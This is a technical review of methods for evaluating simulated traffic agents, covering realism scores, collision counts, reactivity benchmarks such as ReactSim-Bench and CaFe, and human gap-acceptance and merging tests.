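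In the crossing example, scoring each feature separately also misses the link between speed and distance. The recorded car is within 5 m of the crossing for two seconds, always at 5 m/s. The simulated car is that close for about one second, at 8.7 to 10 m/s. If the pedestrian is the nearest road user, the distance feature will reflect the shorter time. But neither the speed histogram nor the distance histogram shows that the recorded driver was slow *when* the pedestrian was near.

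A tester can restore this link with a histogram of speed and distance together. The cell for "5 m/s and within 5 m" would hold 20 of the log's 80 steps and none of the simulated ones. This works for two or three features, but nine features with ten bins each would need a billion cells, and there are only 2,560 simulated values to put in them. Montali and colleagues score each feature separately for this reason, which loses the links between features but makes estimation possible from 32 rollouts. A tester can practically check only the few combinations that matter for the test, such as speed on reaching a crossing, which also allows for differences in timing.

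Work by Chang and colleagues suggests another check, which is to calculate how likely a whole sequence of moves is under a next-token model such as SMART. The model gives each move a probability based on everything that has happened in the scene so far, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the sequence. This takes timing and context into account and doesn't require a recorded future. However, the result depends on how well the reference model predicts human driving, and agents can get a high value by always making the most likely move. When Chang and colleagues trained agents to raise this likelihood, the agents became less varied. Adding the likelihood to a reward for reaching destinations gave a realism score of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for ordinary task rewards and 0.73 for matching the model's whole distribution of moves. A sequence likelihood is therefore more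 useful for finding strange behaviour in individual rollouts than for ranking simulators.

A smaller problem comes from the hard edges of the histogram bins. Suppose one bin runs from 5 to 7.5 m/s and the next from 7.5 to 10 m/s, and the recorded car drives steadily at 7.4 m/s. Simulated cars at 5.1 m/s would get a likelihood of almost 1, while cars at 7.6 m/s would get about 0.00004. Cornelisse found such jumps in the distance to the nearest object, but doesn't know how much they affect final scores. Over thousands of scenes, many probably cancel out. Moving the bin edges slightly and rescoring would show whether the jumps affect a particular comparison, and a kernel density estimate would remove the edges.

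### When the recorded driver chose something else

In a scene that Chang and colleagues describe, the recorded car turned into a car park, while their simulated car drove straight on without crossing the kerb. The simulated car's off-road rate was 0.0, but its map score was low, presumably because the recorded car had crossed the mapped road edge to enter the car park. They conclude that the score favours copying the recorded path over valid alternatives.

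A low score on one scene is weak evidence that a simulator is unrealistic. Suppose that 30% of drivers at some spot turn into a car park and 70% go straight on. A simulator with these same probabilities would get only about 0.3 for the off-road component whenever the logged driver turned, because 70% of its rollouts would go straight on. Any simulator that allows for several choices will get some low scores this way, and they should balance out over many scenes.

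The average favours the car that drives straight on because, as with the oncoming driver in the left turn, averaging likelihoods instead of their logarithms favours agents that always make the most common choice. This is nearly the opposite of the fault that the car-park scene suggests. Averaging the logarithms of the scene likelihoods would correct it, as long as the pseudocount kept a single mismatch from dominating the result.

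The example does reveal a problem with the map. Turning into a car park is a normal manoeuvre, but the evaluator puts it in the same category as running off the road, which carries a quarter of the total weight. Extending the drivable area to include car-park entrances would fix this.

The car that stopped in the middle of an empty road in the study by Wang and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because logs regularly show drivers braking for something the sensors missed, and this problem doesn't average out. An agent that sometimes brakes for no visible reason therefore matches the log better. But a simulation has no hidden obstacle, so the planner has to deal with traffic that stops for nothing. A tester can check for this by counting the cars that stop with no vehicle, red light or sharp turn ahead.

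### Which road users count

The evaluator scores only some of the road users that an entrant simulates. Wang and colleagues say the selection favours those that the sensors tracked long enough to measure reliably. Cornelisse adds that Waymo's list of road users to predict is meant to reduce noise. The selection is partly justified, since a score based on badly tracked cars would mean little.

When a metric scores only some road users, the others can behave badly with little effect on the score. They affect it only if they hit a scored road user or get close to one. This matters because a developer testing a planner will run it among all the road users, scored and unscored. To check how much the score misses, a tester can make every unscored road user travel at constant velocity and recompute the score. If the score hardly changes, it provides almost no evidence about how realistically the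 unscored road users behave.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed measuring every moving road user alongside the official score. They compare pooled distributions of speed, angular speed and distance to the nearest road user, and count collisions, road departures and traffic-light violations. This changes some of the results:

| Agents | Collisions by Waymo's count | Moving road users that collided | Scenes with a collision |
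|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 5.50% | 3.13% | 15.1% |
| CAT-K | 4.70% | 3.41% | 15.7% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 3.90% | 2.46% | 10.8% |
| Recorded traffic | not given | 0.56% | 5.2% |

CAT-K has fewer collisions than SMART by Waymo's count but slightly more among moving road users. The sample was only 2% of the validation scenes, so the reversal could be due to chance. The improvement from CRAFT is larger and appears in every column.

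The proposal is a useful addition, but its pooled histograms ignore context, so it can't replace the scene-by-scene score. It also favours CRAFT, whose second network learned from labels for collisions, road departures and traffic-light violations, the same kinds of event that the new measures count. CRAFT had no such label for the distance to the nearest road user, and on that measure it increased the difference between CAT-K and the recordings from 0.0053 to 0.0069. Wang and colleagues suspect that CRAFT encourages larger gaps than human drivers leave.

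Averaging can also give some road users more influence than others. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that rates calculated scene by scene are biased towards scenes with few road users. One crash gives a rate of 50% in a scene with two cars but 5% in a scene with 20. The Waymo score has the same bias because it averages over the road users in each scene before averaging over scenes. Dividing total crashes by total road users gives each road user equal weight, but busy scenes then dominate. Reporting both figures shows whether the choice of average matters.

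### A higher score with more collisions

The 2026 self-play study gives the clearest evidence that the score can be misleading. The test used 10,000 held-out scenes. In each one, the model drove the car that had made the recording, while all other road users followed the log. A collision counted as the model's fault if the other road user was in front and the model's car was moving towards it. This rule excludes collisions in which a replayed car hit the model's car from behind.

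| Agents | Human driving used in training | Realism score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, trained by imitation | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |
| Self-play with some human data | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.1% |

With three hours of human driving, the self-play agents' at-fault rate was 0.6%, and their realism score stayed about the same.

The score correctly gave the lowest rank to the agents trained by self-play alone. They drove much too fast, finishing their trips in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for agents that had seen some human driving, and they caused the most collisions. But SMART had the highest score even though its at-fault collision rate was more than twice that of the agents with the second-highest score.

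When the researchers drove the recorded cars along their own paths in the simulator, the collision rate was 0.0%, so human error can't explain the models' collisions. Both models collided more often than the human drivers, and SMART was further from the human rate, even though it had the higher score.

The result has limits. Real drivers usually react to others, but replayed traffic doesn't, so the test favours agents that are good at avoiding people who don't react. The self-play agents' advantage over SMART also nearly disappeared in the 200 scenes where the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. SMART's at-fault collision rate there was 2.7%, and the best self-play agents with human data had rates from 2.1% to 2.8%. The paper's own figures don't support its claim that its agents kept the same margin over SMART in these scenes. The study does show that a difference of 0.03 in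 the realism score doesn't reveal which agents are less likely to drive into someone, so testers need to report at-fault collisions separately.

### Whether simulated drivers should make human mistakes

Cornelisse proposes separating safety from realism. She would require simulated agents to avoid collisions and road departures in ordinary driving, and would measure how human-like they are in other ways. By this standard, her error-free driver is an ideal simulated agent, and its score of 0.72 makes no sense.

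Montali and colleagues instead want simulated traffic to match real traffic, including distracted drivers and crashes. They say an algorithm that minimises collisions is "trimming the tail of the distribution". They also warn that entrants who delete rollouts with crashes may delete those in which the ego vehicle caused the crash, which would make the planner look safer than it is.

For testing a planner, Montali and colleagues have the better argument. If every simulated driver is attentive, testers can't learn whether the planner can cope with one who isn't. Cornelisse focuses mainly on software that has to drive among people, where the goal is to avoid mistakes. She acknowledges that Waymo designed its score to measure how well distributions match.

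But this argument applies only to real mistakes, and nearly all the collisions in the log are labelling errors. Agents therefore get credit for reproducing overlapping outlines and almost none for reproducing distracted drivers. Montali and colleagues say that the dataset has few examples of the rare events that occur in real driving, and suggest adding more close calls and collisions. Until someone does, the collision component can't show whether simulated drivers make mistakes as people do.

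The argument also doesn't justify the collisions that simulators produce now. CAT-K's moving road users collided about six times as often as the recorded ones, and false contacts inflate the recorded rate. Removing collisions will bring simulated traffic closer to human driving until it reaches the true human collision rate. Below that rate, it will start to remove rare events that occur in real driving. The true rate in nine-second clips of ordinary driving is too close to zero to estimate from these logs.

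## Testing how agents respond when the planner departs from the recording

A log records only how other road users reacted to what the human driver did, so simulated agents can score well on logs and still respond badly, or not at all, when a new planner acts differently.

### Two drivers with the same score

Suppose that in the log the ego vehicle approaches the junction at 10 m/s. After six seconds it brakes at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds, down to 5 m/s. The car behind starts 20 m back at the same speed and begins to brake one second after the ego vehicle does.

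Two models reproduce this follower exactly. In model A, the driver brakes after travelling 70 m, at the spot where people usually slow for the junction. In model B, the driver brakes one second after the car ahead. Both start braking at seven seconds, so all their features and their Waymo realism scores are identical.

Now a cautious planner brakes in the same way, but at the start. Model B's driver brakes a second later, and the gap settles at 15 m. Model A's driver is still far from the usual braking spot, so it continues at 10 m/s. The gap is 15 m after two seconds and then shrinks by 5 m every second, so the cars collide five seconds from the start.

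More logs would help if they showed cars braking early in many different places, because model A would fit those badly. But a planner may brake where people don't. Also, in many recordings both cars brake for the same red light, so we can't tell from the data whether the follower was responding to the car ahead. This is the causality gap that Rahmani and colleagues describe.

### Keeping the ego model separate from the agents

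In the Waymo challenge the entrant's own software drives the ego vehicle, so it could coordinate the ego vehicle with everyone else. To limit this, Waymo requires entrants to split their simulator into an ego model and an agent model:

$$p(S^{\text{ego}}_{1:T},S^{\text{agents}}_{1:T}\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(S^{\text{ego}}_t\mid s_{<t},c)\;p(S^{\text{agents}}_t\mid s_{<t},c).$$

Here $c$ is the map and the recorded history, $s_{<t}$ is what all road users have done in the simulation before step $t$, and $\pi$ is the ego model. At each step, both models take the same past as input, and neither receives the other's next move. The formula is called a *factorisation* because it writes the probability of the whole future as a product of separate parts.

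Waymo's reason is that developers should be able to use the agents with new releases of the driving software. If one network chose all the moves together, it could make the follower brake at the same instant as the ego vehicle. The rollout would look fine, but the follower would be relying on information that a separate planner doesn't provide.

However, separation doesn't guarantee that agents respond to the planner. *Collision Avoidance Detour for Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting* (Chiu and Smith, 2023) describes the entry that took third place in 2023. Chiu and Smith used two versions of one prediction network, saved one training pass apart. Each version predicted complete eight-second futures for the ego vehicle and the main road users around it. They kept the ego vehicle's path from one version and the other road users' paths from the second. They argue that this satisfies the formula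 because the two parts are independent and use less information than the rules allow.

The algebra is correct, but these agents fix their entire trajectories before the ego vehicle moves, so they cannot respond to a planner. That is why the challenge also requires closed-loop simulation. Montali and colleagues give a separate but open-loop procedure as their example of an invalid entry.

*The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Qian, Xiu and Tian, 2023) describes MTR+++, whose network proposed six paths for every road user, including the ego vehicle. A search then picked one path for each so that few of them collided. The ego vehicle's next two seconds therefore depended on what the others were about to do, which is hard to reconcile with the factorisation.

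Waymo checks both requirements by hand. It would still need to do so if it ran the entrants' software, because a program that stores information between calls could plan all eight seconds at the first call and then release the plan one step at a time. Montali and colleagues say that automatic checking would require an interface that prevents such storage. They also suggest running the agents with a planner that the entrant doesn't control, which would reward agents that respond well.

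### Discarding collisions afterwards

Chiu and Smith's program checked each set of predicted futures for collisions and drew a new set if it found one, up to ten draws in all. This kind of filtering can hide a planner's faults. Suppose a planner turns in front of the oncoming car in 20% of rollouts and always causes a crash. With up to ten draws, a crash remains only if all ten draws contain one, which has a probability of

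$$0.2^{10}\approx 0.0000001.$$

If testers discard faulty rollouts without checking who was at fault, a planner that crashes one time in five would look almost perfectly safe. Montali and colleagues warn about this danger. Testers who have to discard rollouts should first work out who caused each crash and count the planner's own crashes as failures.

Neither team gained much realism this way. Chiu and Smith's filter detected collisions only when the centres of two road users came within 0.1 m of each other. Two cars scraping side by side have centres nearly 2 m apart, so the filter must have missed most collisions. On 287 scenes, Qian and colleagues' search raised the score from 0.4743 to 0.4753, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

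### Taking the ego vehicle out of the model's control

A simple check is to make the ego vehicle repeat its recorded path while the model drives everyone else. Because the ego vehicle does what it really did, the other road users' behavior can still be compared with the recording. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues ran this check on 4,393 Waymo scenes in *Beyond Simulation* (2025). In one scene, the ego vehicle had stopped for a yellow light. The model TrafficBots V1.5 drove it through the junction when controlling everyone, but when the ego vehicle stopped as recorded, the simulated car behind drove into it.

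Schofield and colleagues counted the scenes in which the realism score fell by more than 0.05 once the ego vehicle followed its recording. They calculated the score both with and without the ego vehicle, and counted a scene if either score fell by that much. This happened in 0.6% of scenes for SMART, 16.7% for TrafficBots V1.5 and 35.6% for GUMP, although GUMP had a higher ordinary score than TrafficBots V1.5 (0.702 against 0.662).

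The result also depends on which road users are scored. When Schofield and colleagues added everyone whose presence had affected the ego vehicle's driving, the figure for TrafficBots V1.5 rose from 16.7% to 24.8%. Waymo's selection evidently leaves out some of the road users that matter most to a planner.

Schofield and colleagues reduced the problem by moving a random 10% of road users along their recorded paths during training, so that the model learned to handle road users it couldn't control. The share of scenes with a sharp fall dropped from 16.7% to 7.2%, while the ordinary score hardly changed (0.662 to 0.655).

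They attribute SMART's good result to its training on recorded histories, in which it never controlled the other road users. But a replayed ego vehicle also behaves exactly like those in SMART's training data. A tester has to move the ego vehicle off its recorded path to find out whether SMART can handle new behaviour.

### ReactSim-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built ReactSim-Bench for this purpose, using 2,636 scenes from nuPlan. Each scene has one second of history and eight seconds of simulation. The ego vehicle follows a prepared path that differs from the recorded one. The model under test controls up to 63 of the nearest road users and doesn't know the ego vehicle's path in advance.

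The ego paths depart from the log in three ways:

- **Longitudinal (937 scenes).** The ego vehicle follows roughly the recorded path but speeds up, slows down or stops at different times.
- **Directional (799 scenes).** It goes somewhere else, for example by turning left where the human driver went straight on.
- **Lateral (900 scenes).** It heads the same way but changes lane, merges at a different point or drives further to one side.

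Zhang and colleagues created these paths by removing the route instructions from a learned planner, increasing the randomness of its choices and running it 16 times in each scene. A filter rejected paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, were physically impossible or put no pressure on other traffic. It also rejected paths where the ego vehicle drove into something stationary or slow. People then checked that other drivers could reasonably avoid a collision, and chose one path per scene. When the other road users followed the log, at least one came within half a second of hitting the ego vehicle in 98.14% of scenes.

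The benchmark has seven measures. Two concern danger to the ego vehicle:

- **At-fault collisions** are the number of simulated vehicles per scene that hit the ego vehicle and are to blame. A vehicle is to blame if its front bumper strikes the ego vehicle, if the ego vehicle is stationary, or if the simulated vehicle has left the road. The count excludes collisions in which the simulated vehicle is stationary or the ego vehicle hits it from behind.
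- **Risky approaches** are the number of vehicles per scene whose time to collision with the ego vehicle ahead falls below 0.5 seconds.

The other five are the rates of collisions between simulated road users, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, impossible acceleration (above 6 m/s² in either direction) and impossible steering (a turning radius below about 3.3 m).

Zhang and colleagues retrained six models on nuPlan and let each replan twice a second. The third column of this table gives the collision count in their comparison test, where the model also drove the ego vehicle:

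| Model | At-fault collisions per scene, ego off the log | At-fault collisions per scene, model drives ego | Risky approaches per scene | Impossible acceleration | Impossible steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | not given | 1.538 | 0.16% | 2.51% |
| CTG (diffusion) | 0.620 | 0.253 | 0.948 | 10.87% | 7.08% |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.228 | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| MTR (motion prediction) | 0.146 | 0.078 | 0.582 | 0.64% | 14.29% |
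| CAT-K (next-token) | 0.143 | 0.010 | 0.403 | 10.25% | 5.02% |
| SMART (next-token) | 0.142 | 0.013 | 0.398 | 9.74% | 4.83% |
| TrajTok (next-token) | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.417 | 3.23% | 3.93% |

All six models respond to some extent, since they collide much less often than replayed traffic. But even the best has about one at-fault collision for every seven scenes. SMART, which had passed Schofield and colleagues' check, collided 11 times as often in this test as when it drove the ego vehicle itself. Part of that increase must come from the ego paths, which Zhang and colleagues chose because they create conflicts.

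The top three are effectively tied, because the gap between TrajTok and CAT-K is five collisions in 2,636 scenes. Still, CAT-K's extra training, which keeps agents close to the log, did not visibly improve reactivity. Comparing MTR and CTG shows more clearly that closeness to the log is a poor guide to reactivity. CTG stayed closer to the log than MTR (1.94 m away on average, against 2.55 m) and scored better on motion likelihood, but had more than four times as many at-fault collisions.

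In a merging scene, the ego vehicle joined a main road earlier than it had in the log. When CTG controlled the car behind, that car stayed close to its recorded path and hit the ego vehicle. Under CAT-K it slowed, but not enough, and under TrajTok it braked in time.

Replanning more often generally reduced collisions, though not for every model. This supports the earlier concern that agents set to replan rarely to improve their realism score respond too slowly to a planner.

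The prepared ego paths never react to anyone, so the test is the same for every model. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues instead let a separate planner drive the ego vehicle among AutoWorld's agents. The ego vehicle was in a collision in 10.48% of cases with a rule-based planner and 13.05% with a learned one. Among the agents of a rival simulator, Nexus, the rates were 34.51% and 38.29%. This setup is closer to how developers use simulators, but the collision rates combine the agents' mistakes with the planner's.

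### Avoiding a crash is not the same as responding like a person

None of ReactSim-Bench's measures compares a response with a human one, so clearly unrealistic traffic could get excellent results on nearly every measure. For example, every simulated car could brake at 5 m/s² as soon as the simulation began and then stay put. Cars travelling at 10 m/s would stop in two seconds. They would stay on the road, within the acceleration limit and out of most collisions, and it wouldn't count against them if the ego vehicle hit them later.

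The collision count also has no human baseline, because nobody has put human drivers in the same 2,636 situations. People would presumably avoid most of these conflicts. An agent may avoid a crash in a way that no driver could. MTR's steering was impossible in 14.29% of steps, compared with 2.51% for the recorded traffic. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether this happened while MTR's cars were avoiding the ego vehicle, but a tester could check.

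### Catching agents that react too early

An agent can also respond to something it couldn't have seen. In *CaFe*, Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) studied simulators in which a tester instructs one car in words, for example to cut in late ahead of another. In some of these simulators, the second car slows before the first has moved sideways, because the second car's network has access to the instruction or to the first car's planned path. The dangerous situation the tester wanted then never occurs.

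Their test runs the scene twice with the same random numbers, first with the instructions and then without them. In the second run, the cars that had instructions repeat their motion from the first. All visible causes are then identical, so if an uninstructed road user moves differently, the instructions must have affected it by some hidden route.

When every agent had access to all the instructions, 82.7% of nearby moving road users ended up more than 0.5 m from where they were in the paired run. When agents had access only to one another's planned motion, 26.7% did. With CaFe, which gives each agent only predictions based on what others have visibly done, the figure was 0.0%. The realism scores were nearly the same, at 0.7651 when every agent had access to the instructions and 0.7631 for CaFe, so they did not reveal the problem.

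Hiding the plans isn't enough to make agents respond well. A version whose agents saw only past motion and didn't predict what others would do next also scored 0.0%, but its cars hit the instructed car in 9.8% of runs, compared with 5.8% for CaFe.

Tung and colleagues do compare responses with a recorded human reaction, but only loosely. The second car passes if it has slowed by at least 0.5 m/s within three seconds of the human driver's reaction. In the early-braking example, a follower reacting three seconds after model B's driver would still pass, even though the gap would have shrunk to 5 m by then.

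### A procedure for testing responses

A tester can combine these methods to compare agents more closely with people. The example here is a planner that brakes early, but the same steps work for a lane change or a turn.

1. **Choose the deviations.** Start with the ways in which the planner under test actually departs from the logs, and vary their strength, for example by braking at 1, 2.5 and 4 m/s². Include some that human drivers also make, so that recorded responses exist. Add a control case in which the agent has no reason to respond, such as the ego vehicle braking well behind it.

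2. **Fix the ego vehicle's motion.** Prepare two ego paths that are identical up to a chosen moment, after which the ego vehicle brakes in only one of them. Run both with the same random numbers, many times over. Any difference between the agents before that moment means that they have access to the ego vehicle's plan. If the simulator doesn't allow fixed random numbers, compare averages over many rollouts instead.

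3. **Measure the delay and size of the response.** The delay could be the time from the start of the ego vehicle's braking until the follower has slowed by 0.5 m/s. For model B, it is 1.2 seconds. The size includes the hardest braking (2.5 m/s²) and the smallest gap (15 m). Record the share of rollouts with no response separately, since an average delay would leave them out. The first few seconds are the most informative, because an ego vehicle on a fixed path soon starts to behave oddly towards traffic that has reacted to it.

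4. **Find matching human responses.** Search the logs for followers with a similar speed, gap and distance to the junction, behind a car that braked about as hard. Then check why each follower slowed. Tung and colleagues do this with a "ghost", an imaginary copy of the car that continues along its path as if the driver hadn't reacted. If the ghost would have run into another road user who got to that spot first, that road user is the likely cause. If it would have reached a red light's stop line first, the light is. They applied this to 531,099 Waymo scenes and found an average of 10.2 reactions per scene, 1.6 of them to red lights, so common situations should have plenty of matches.

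5. **Compare the distributions.** Suppose four matched drivers had delays of 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4 seconds. Model B's delay is always 1.2 seconds, which is plausible for one driver. But the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of delays is 0.5 seconds, because model B's drivers react sooner on average and never vary. A real comparison would need far more than four drivers, and should measure simulated and recorded responses in exactly the same way.

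The different braking strengths in step 1 also test whether an agent's reaction time changes with how hard the car ahead brakes. According to *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models in which drivers act once they have gathered enough evidence of a conflict, the timing of human responses depends on how the conflict develops. In real near misses, a reference model with a fixed reaction time started braking later than human drivers did. Model B always waits one second, so it would probably fail this test even though it avoids the crash.

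Logs will contain few matches for a planner's most unusual manoeuvres. Driving simulator experiments can fill some of these gaps because researchers can put many people in the same emergency. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) shows how to use such data. The researchers adjusted their driver model by hand to match human responses in two situations, a conflict with a vehicle ahead and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. They then kept the same settings and tested the model against people's responses to a car that failed to give way at a junction. Learned traffic agents also need to be tested on human responses that their developers didn't use for training or tuning.

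## Testing specific human behaviours: merging, yielding and crossing the road

Traffic researchers and psychologists have spent decades measuring how people merge, give way and cross roads, and have found many regularities. For example, pedestrians are more likely to step out when the next car is six seconds away than when it is two. A tester can check for the same regularities in simulated agents by applying the analysis used for people and comparing the results.

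A test like this can show a developer what is wrong. A low likelihood for speed could have many causes, but the fault is obvious if simulated pedestrians often step out in front of cars two seconds away. The test also doesn't need a recording of the same scene, because the regularity it checks holds across many scenes. But it covers only one behaviour, and a simulator that reproduces road crossing well may still reproduce merging badly.

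### Merging and changing lanes

*Beyond RMSE* set the pattern for this approach in 2022 by comparing three prediction models with drivers recorded on two American highways, US101 and the more congested I-80. Each model received three seconds of motion and predicted a vehicle's next five seconds. CSP-LSTM is a neural network that accounts for nearby vehicles. IPBT combines candidate paths and speed profiles, and revises them if vehicles would collide. BIP-KM infers a driver's goal from the vehicle's own past motion and ignores all other traffic.

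| Behaviour | Recorded drivers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle due at the merging point first goes first | Clear on both highways | All three matched it closely |
| Highway drivers change lane to let a merging vehicle in | Significant in one of ten comparisons | No significant effect in any model |
| Drivers move to a faster lane when closing on the vehicle ahead | Clear on US101, steady rate on I-80 | Two largely matched US101; on I-80 all failed beyond the shortest time window |
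| Drivers keep at least 0.3 m from other vehicles | Nearly always | Generally worse than people |

For the merging order, the study calculated how far ahead the merging vehicle was in time:

$$T=\frac{d_h}{v_h}-\frac{d_m}{v_m}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the merging point and $v$ is the speed, with subscript $h$ for the highway vehicle and $m$ for the merging one. If the highway vehicle is 60 m away at 20 m/s and the merging vehicle is 30 m away at 15 m/s, the highway vehicle will reach the merging point in three seconds and the merging vehicle in two, so the merging vehicle leads by one second. The models matched the human pattern closely, with $R^2$ above 0.99 on both highways.

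However, BIP-KM passed this test even though it does not respond to other vehicles. If both drivers keep their speed, the one due first arrives first, so passing the test is weak evidence that a model captures interaction. Cases where both drivers are due at nearly the same time are more informative, because one of them has to give way.

The courtesy test does cover near-ties. It measures whether highway drivers change lane more often when the two vehicles are due within a second of each other. On US101 they did, when the analysis started five seconds before the merge ($p=0.0367$), and none of the models reproduced this. But the evidence for the human behaviour is weak, because the study tested five starting times on two highways and mentions no correction for multiple tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. That figure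 is only a rough guide because these tests overlap, but one significant result in ten is still a poor standard for judging a model.

CSP-LSTM had the lowest average error after five seconds (4.49 m, against 5.62 m for IPBT and 6.21 m for BIP-KM), but it predicted the fewest lane changes around merges on both highways. The analysis may partly explain the low count, because it used only each model's most likely prediction. If a driver has a 30% chance of changing lane, the most likely prediction is that the driver will stay in lane, so even a perfect model would show no lane changes in such cases. Testers can avoid this by sampling rollouts according to their probabilities.

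The models also predicted each vehicle among neighbours that followed their recorded paths, so the results don't show how the models would behave in closed loop. Nobody seems to have repeated the three highway tests on the agents that now lead the Waymo challenge, but Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober (2025), in *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions*, found that interactions remain hard to learn from data alone. They compared several ways of describing interactions to the same network. Its predictions got worse more often than not when it had to work out the connections between road users itself, and often got clearly better when those connections were stated explicitly, for example as which of two vehicles passes first.

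### How an encounter begins and ends

In *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure how drivers respond to a conflict. They record the time to collision and the relative speed when a driver starts and finishes adjusting speed, and how long the adjustment takes. Relative speed here is the rate at which the vehicles approach each other, and it is negative if they are separating.

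Suppose the ego vehicle has slowed to 5 m/s and the car behind is 20 m back at 10 m/s. Its driver brakes at 2.5 m/s² for 1.6 seconds. Over that time, the relative speed falls from 5 to 1 m/s and the time to collision rises from 4 to 15.2 seconds. If a second driver brakes in the same way but starts a second later, the time to collision rises from 3 to 10.2 seconds. The two drivers' cars would end up only 4 m apart, but their times to collision show that the second driver braked later.

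Hu and colleagues tested their agent on encounters at one intersection in the INTERACTION dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. They compared simulated and recorded values using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so lower figures are better. The rival was SMART. The agent learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and the table shows it at both stages:

| Measure | SMART | Agent after imitation only | Finished agent |
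|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision at the start | 0.044 | 0.121 | 0.013 |
| Relative speed at the start | 0.053 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Length of the adjustment | 0.423 | 0.717 | 0.254 |
| Time to collision at the end | 0.057 | 0.133 | 0.025 |
| Relative speed at the end | 0.214 | 0.657 | 0.028 |

The finished agent and SMART were almost equally close to the log, with average displacement errors of 0.57 m and 0.59 m. But the agent reduced the difference in final relative speed by 87%, so displacement error evidently leaves out a lot about how an encounter ends.

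The comparison is weaker evidence that the agent is more realistic. In the reinforcement stage, Hu and colleagues rewarded the agent when its values on these same five measures were common in the training recordings. Before that stage, it did worse than SMART on all five. SMART also ran with placeholder map inputs, while the new agent received a real map and a goal position. An agent trained only at a different intersection still beat SMART on all five measures, so it hadn't merely memorised the test site, but SMART had the same disadvantage in that test.

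The experiment on blocked views is more convincing because it changes only one part of the agent. Hu and colleagues worked out which vehicles each driver could see and hid the rest from the agent. In encounters with an obstructed view, this halved the difference in the length of the adjustment, from 0.646 to 0.317. The initial relative speed hardly changed (0.160 to 0.164). An agent that knows about a car hidden behind a lorry can adjust to it in ways no human driver could, which would make a planner's job easier than it should be.

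### A worked gap-acceptance test

A gap is the time until the next vehicle arrives, and the basic question is what share of people accept gaps of each length. These figures are illustrative:

| Gap | People | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 4 s | 50% | 19% | 50% |
| 6 s | 95% | 81% | 80% |

The usual next step is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to each column. Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, used a convenient form of it for drivers turning left across oncoming traffic:

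$$P(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-2\ln(19)\,\dfrac{x-m}{w}\right)}.$$

Here $x$ is the gap, $m$ is the gap that people accept half the time, and $w$ is the width of the curve, meaning how much longer a gap must be for acceptance to rise from 5% to 95%. The fits give:

| | Gap accepted half the time ($m$) | Width ($w$) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Simulator A | 5.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Simulator B | 4.0 s | 8.5 s |

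Simulator A's pedestrians are as consistent as people but typically need a gap one second longer. A planner tested among them would meet too few pedestrians stepping out in front of it, so it might look safer than it is. Simulator B's pedestrians typically need the same gap as people and, if the three gaps are equally common, accept the same share overall, 50%. But they step out in front of a car two seconds away four times as often as people do, and they refuse a fifth of the six-second gaps. A planner tested among them would face too many emergencies and too many pedestrians who wait unnecessarily.

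The test needs enough decisions to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 20 people and 20 agents at the two-second gap, one acceptance against four could easily be chance ($p\approx0.34$ by Fisher's exact test). With 100 of each, 5 against 20 would be a clear difference. Three gap lengths are also too few to check whether a logistic curve fits. *Cognitive—Motor Interference in an Ecologically Valid Street Crossing Scenario* used nine, from 2 to 6 seconds in half-second steps, but presented them in rising order, so the longest gaps always came after the longest waits. People may accept shorter gaps once they have waited a while, so agents need to face the same sequence as the people they are compared with.

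The tester also needs a rule for what counts as accepting a gap. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* counted a gap as accepted once the participant had walked more than 1 m across a 6 m road. The analysis also allowed for differences between participants, because a pooled curve can hide them. Suppose half of all people accept any gap above three seconds and the other half accept only gaps above five. Then 50% of people accept a four-second gap. Agents that each accept a four-second gap with 50% probability would produce the same figure. But if the gap is repeated, the people who rejected it the first time keep waiting, while 94% of the agents have crossed after four gaps. Repeating the same gap therefore shows whether individual agents behave consistently.

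Decision time is also a useful measure for drivers turning left. The model in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* explains both which gaps human drivers accept and how quickly they respond, and it also predicted decisions in conditions it wasn't fitted to. A simulated driver who accepts the right gaps but always sets off instantly would fail on response time.

### Approaching speed and yielding cues

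People don't judge a gap by time alone. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, modelled an experiment in which 20 people stood at a virtual zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt it was safe to cross. The cars ignored them, so everyone faced the same approaches. Its conditions make good tests for simulated pedestrians:

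| What people tend to do | Conditions to compare |
|---|---|
| Accept a gap more often if the car is faster and further away | A car 31.8 m away at 25 km/h and one 63.6 m away at 50 km/h, both due in 4.58 s |
| Cross sooner in front of a yielding car that approaches slowly | Cars due in the same time at 25 and 50 km/h, both stopping 4 m away |
| Cross sooner if a yielding car stops further back | Cars at 50 km/h stopping 4 m and 8 m away |

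When two cars are the same number of seconds away, pedestrians are more likely to cross in front of the faster one. This is risky, since a faster car does more harm if the pedestrian has misjudged the gap. Earlier researchers called this tendency a bias, while Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that it may be a sensible adaptation to imprecise eyesight. Either way, it is a good test of a simulated pedestrian, because an agent that works from exact positions and speeds could easily treat both cars alike.

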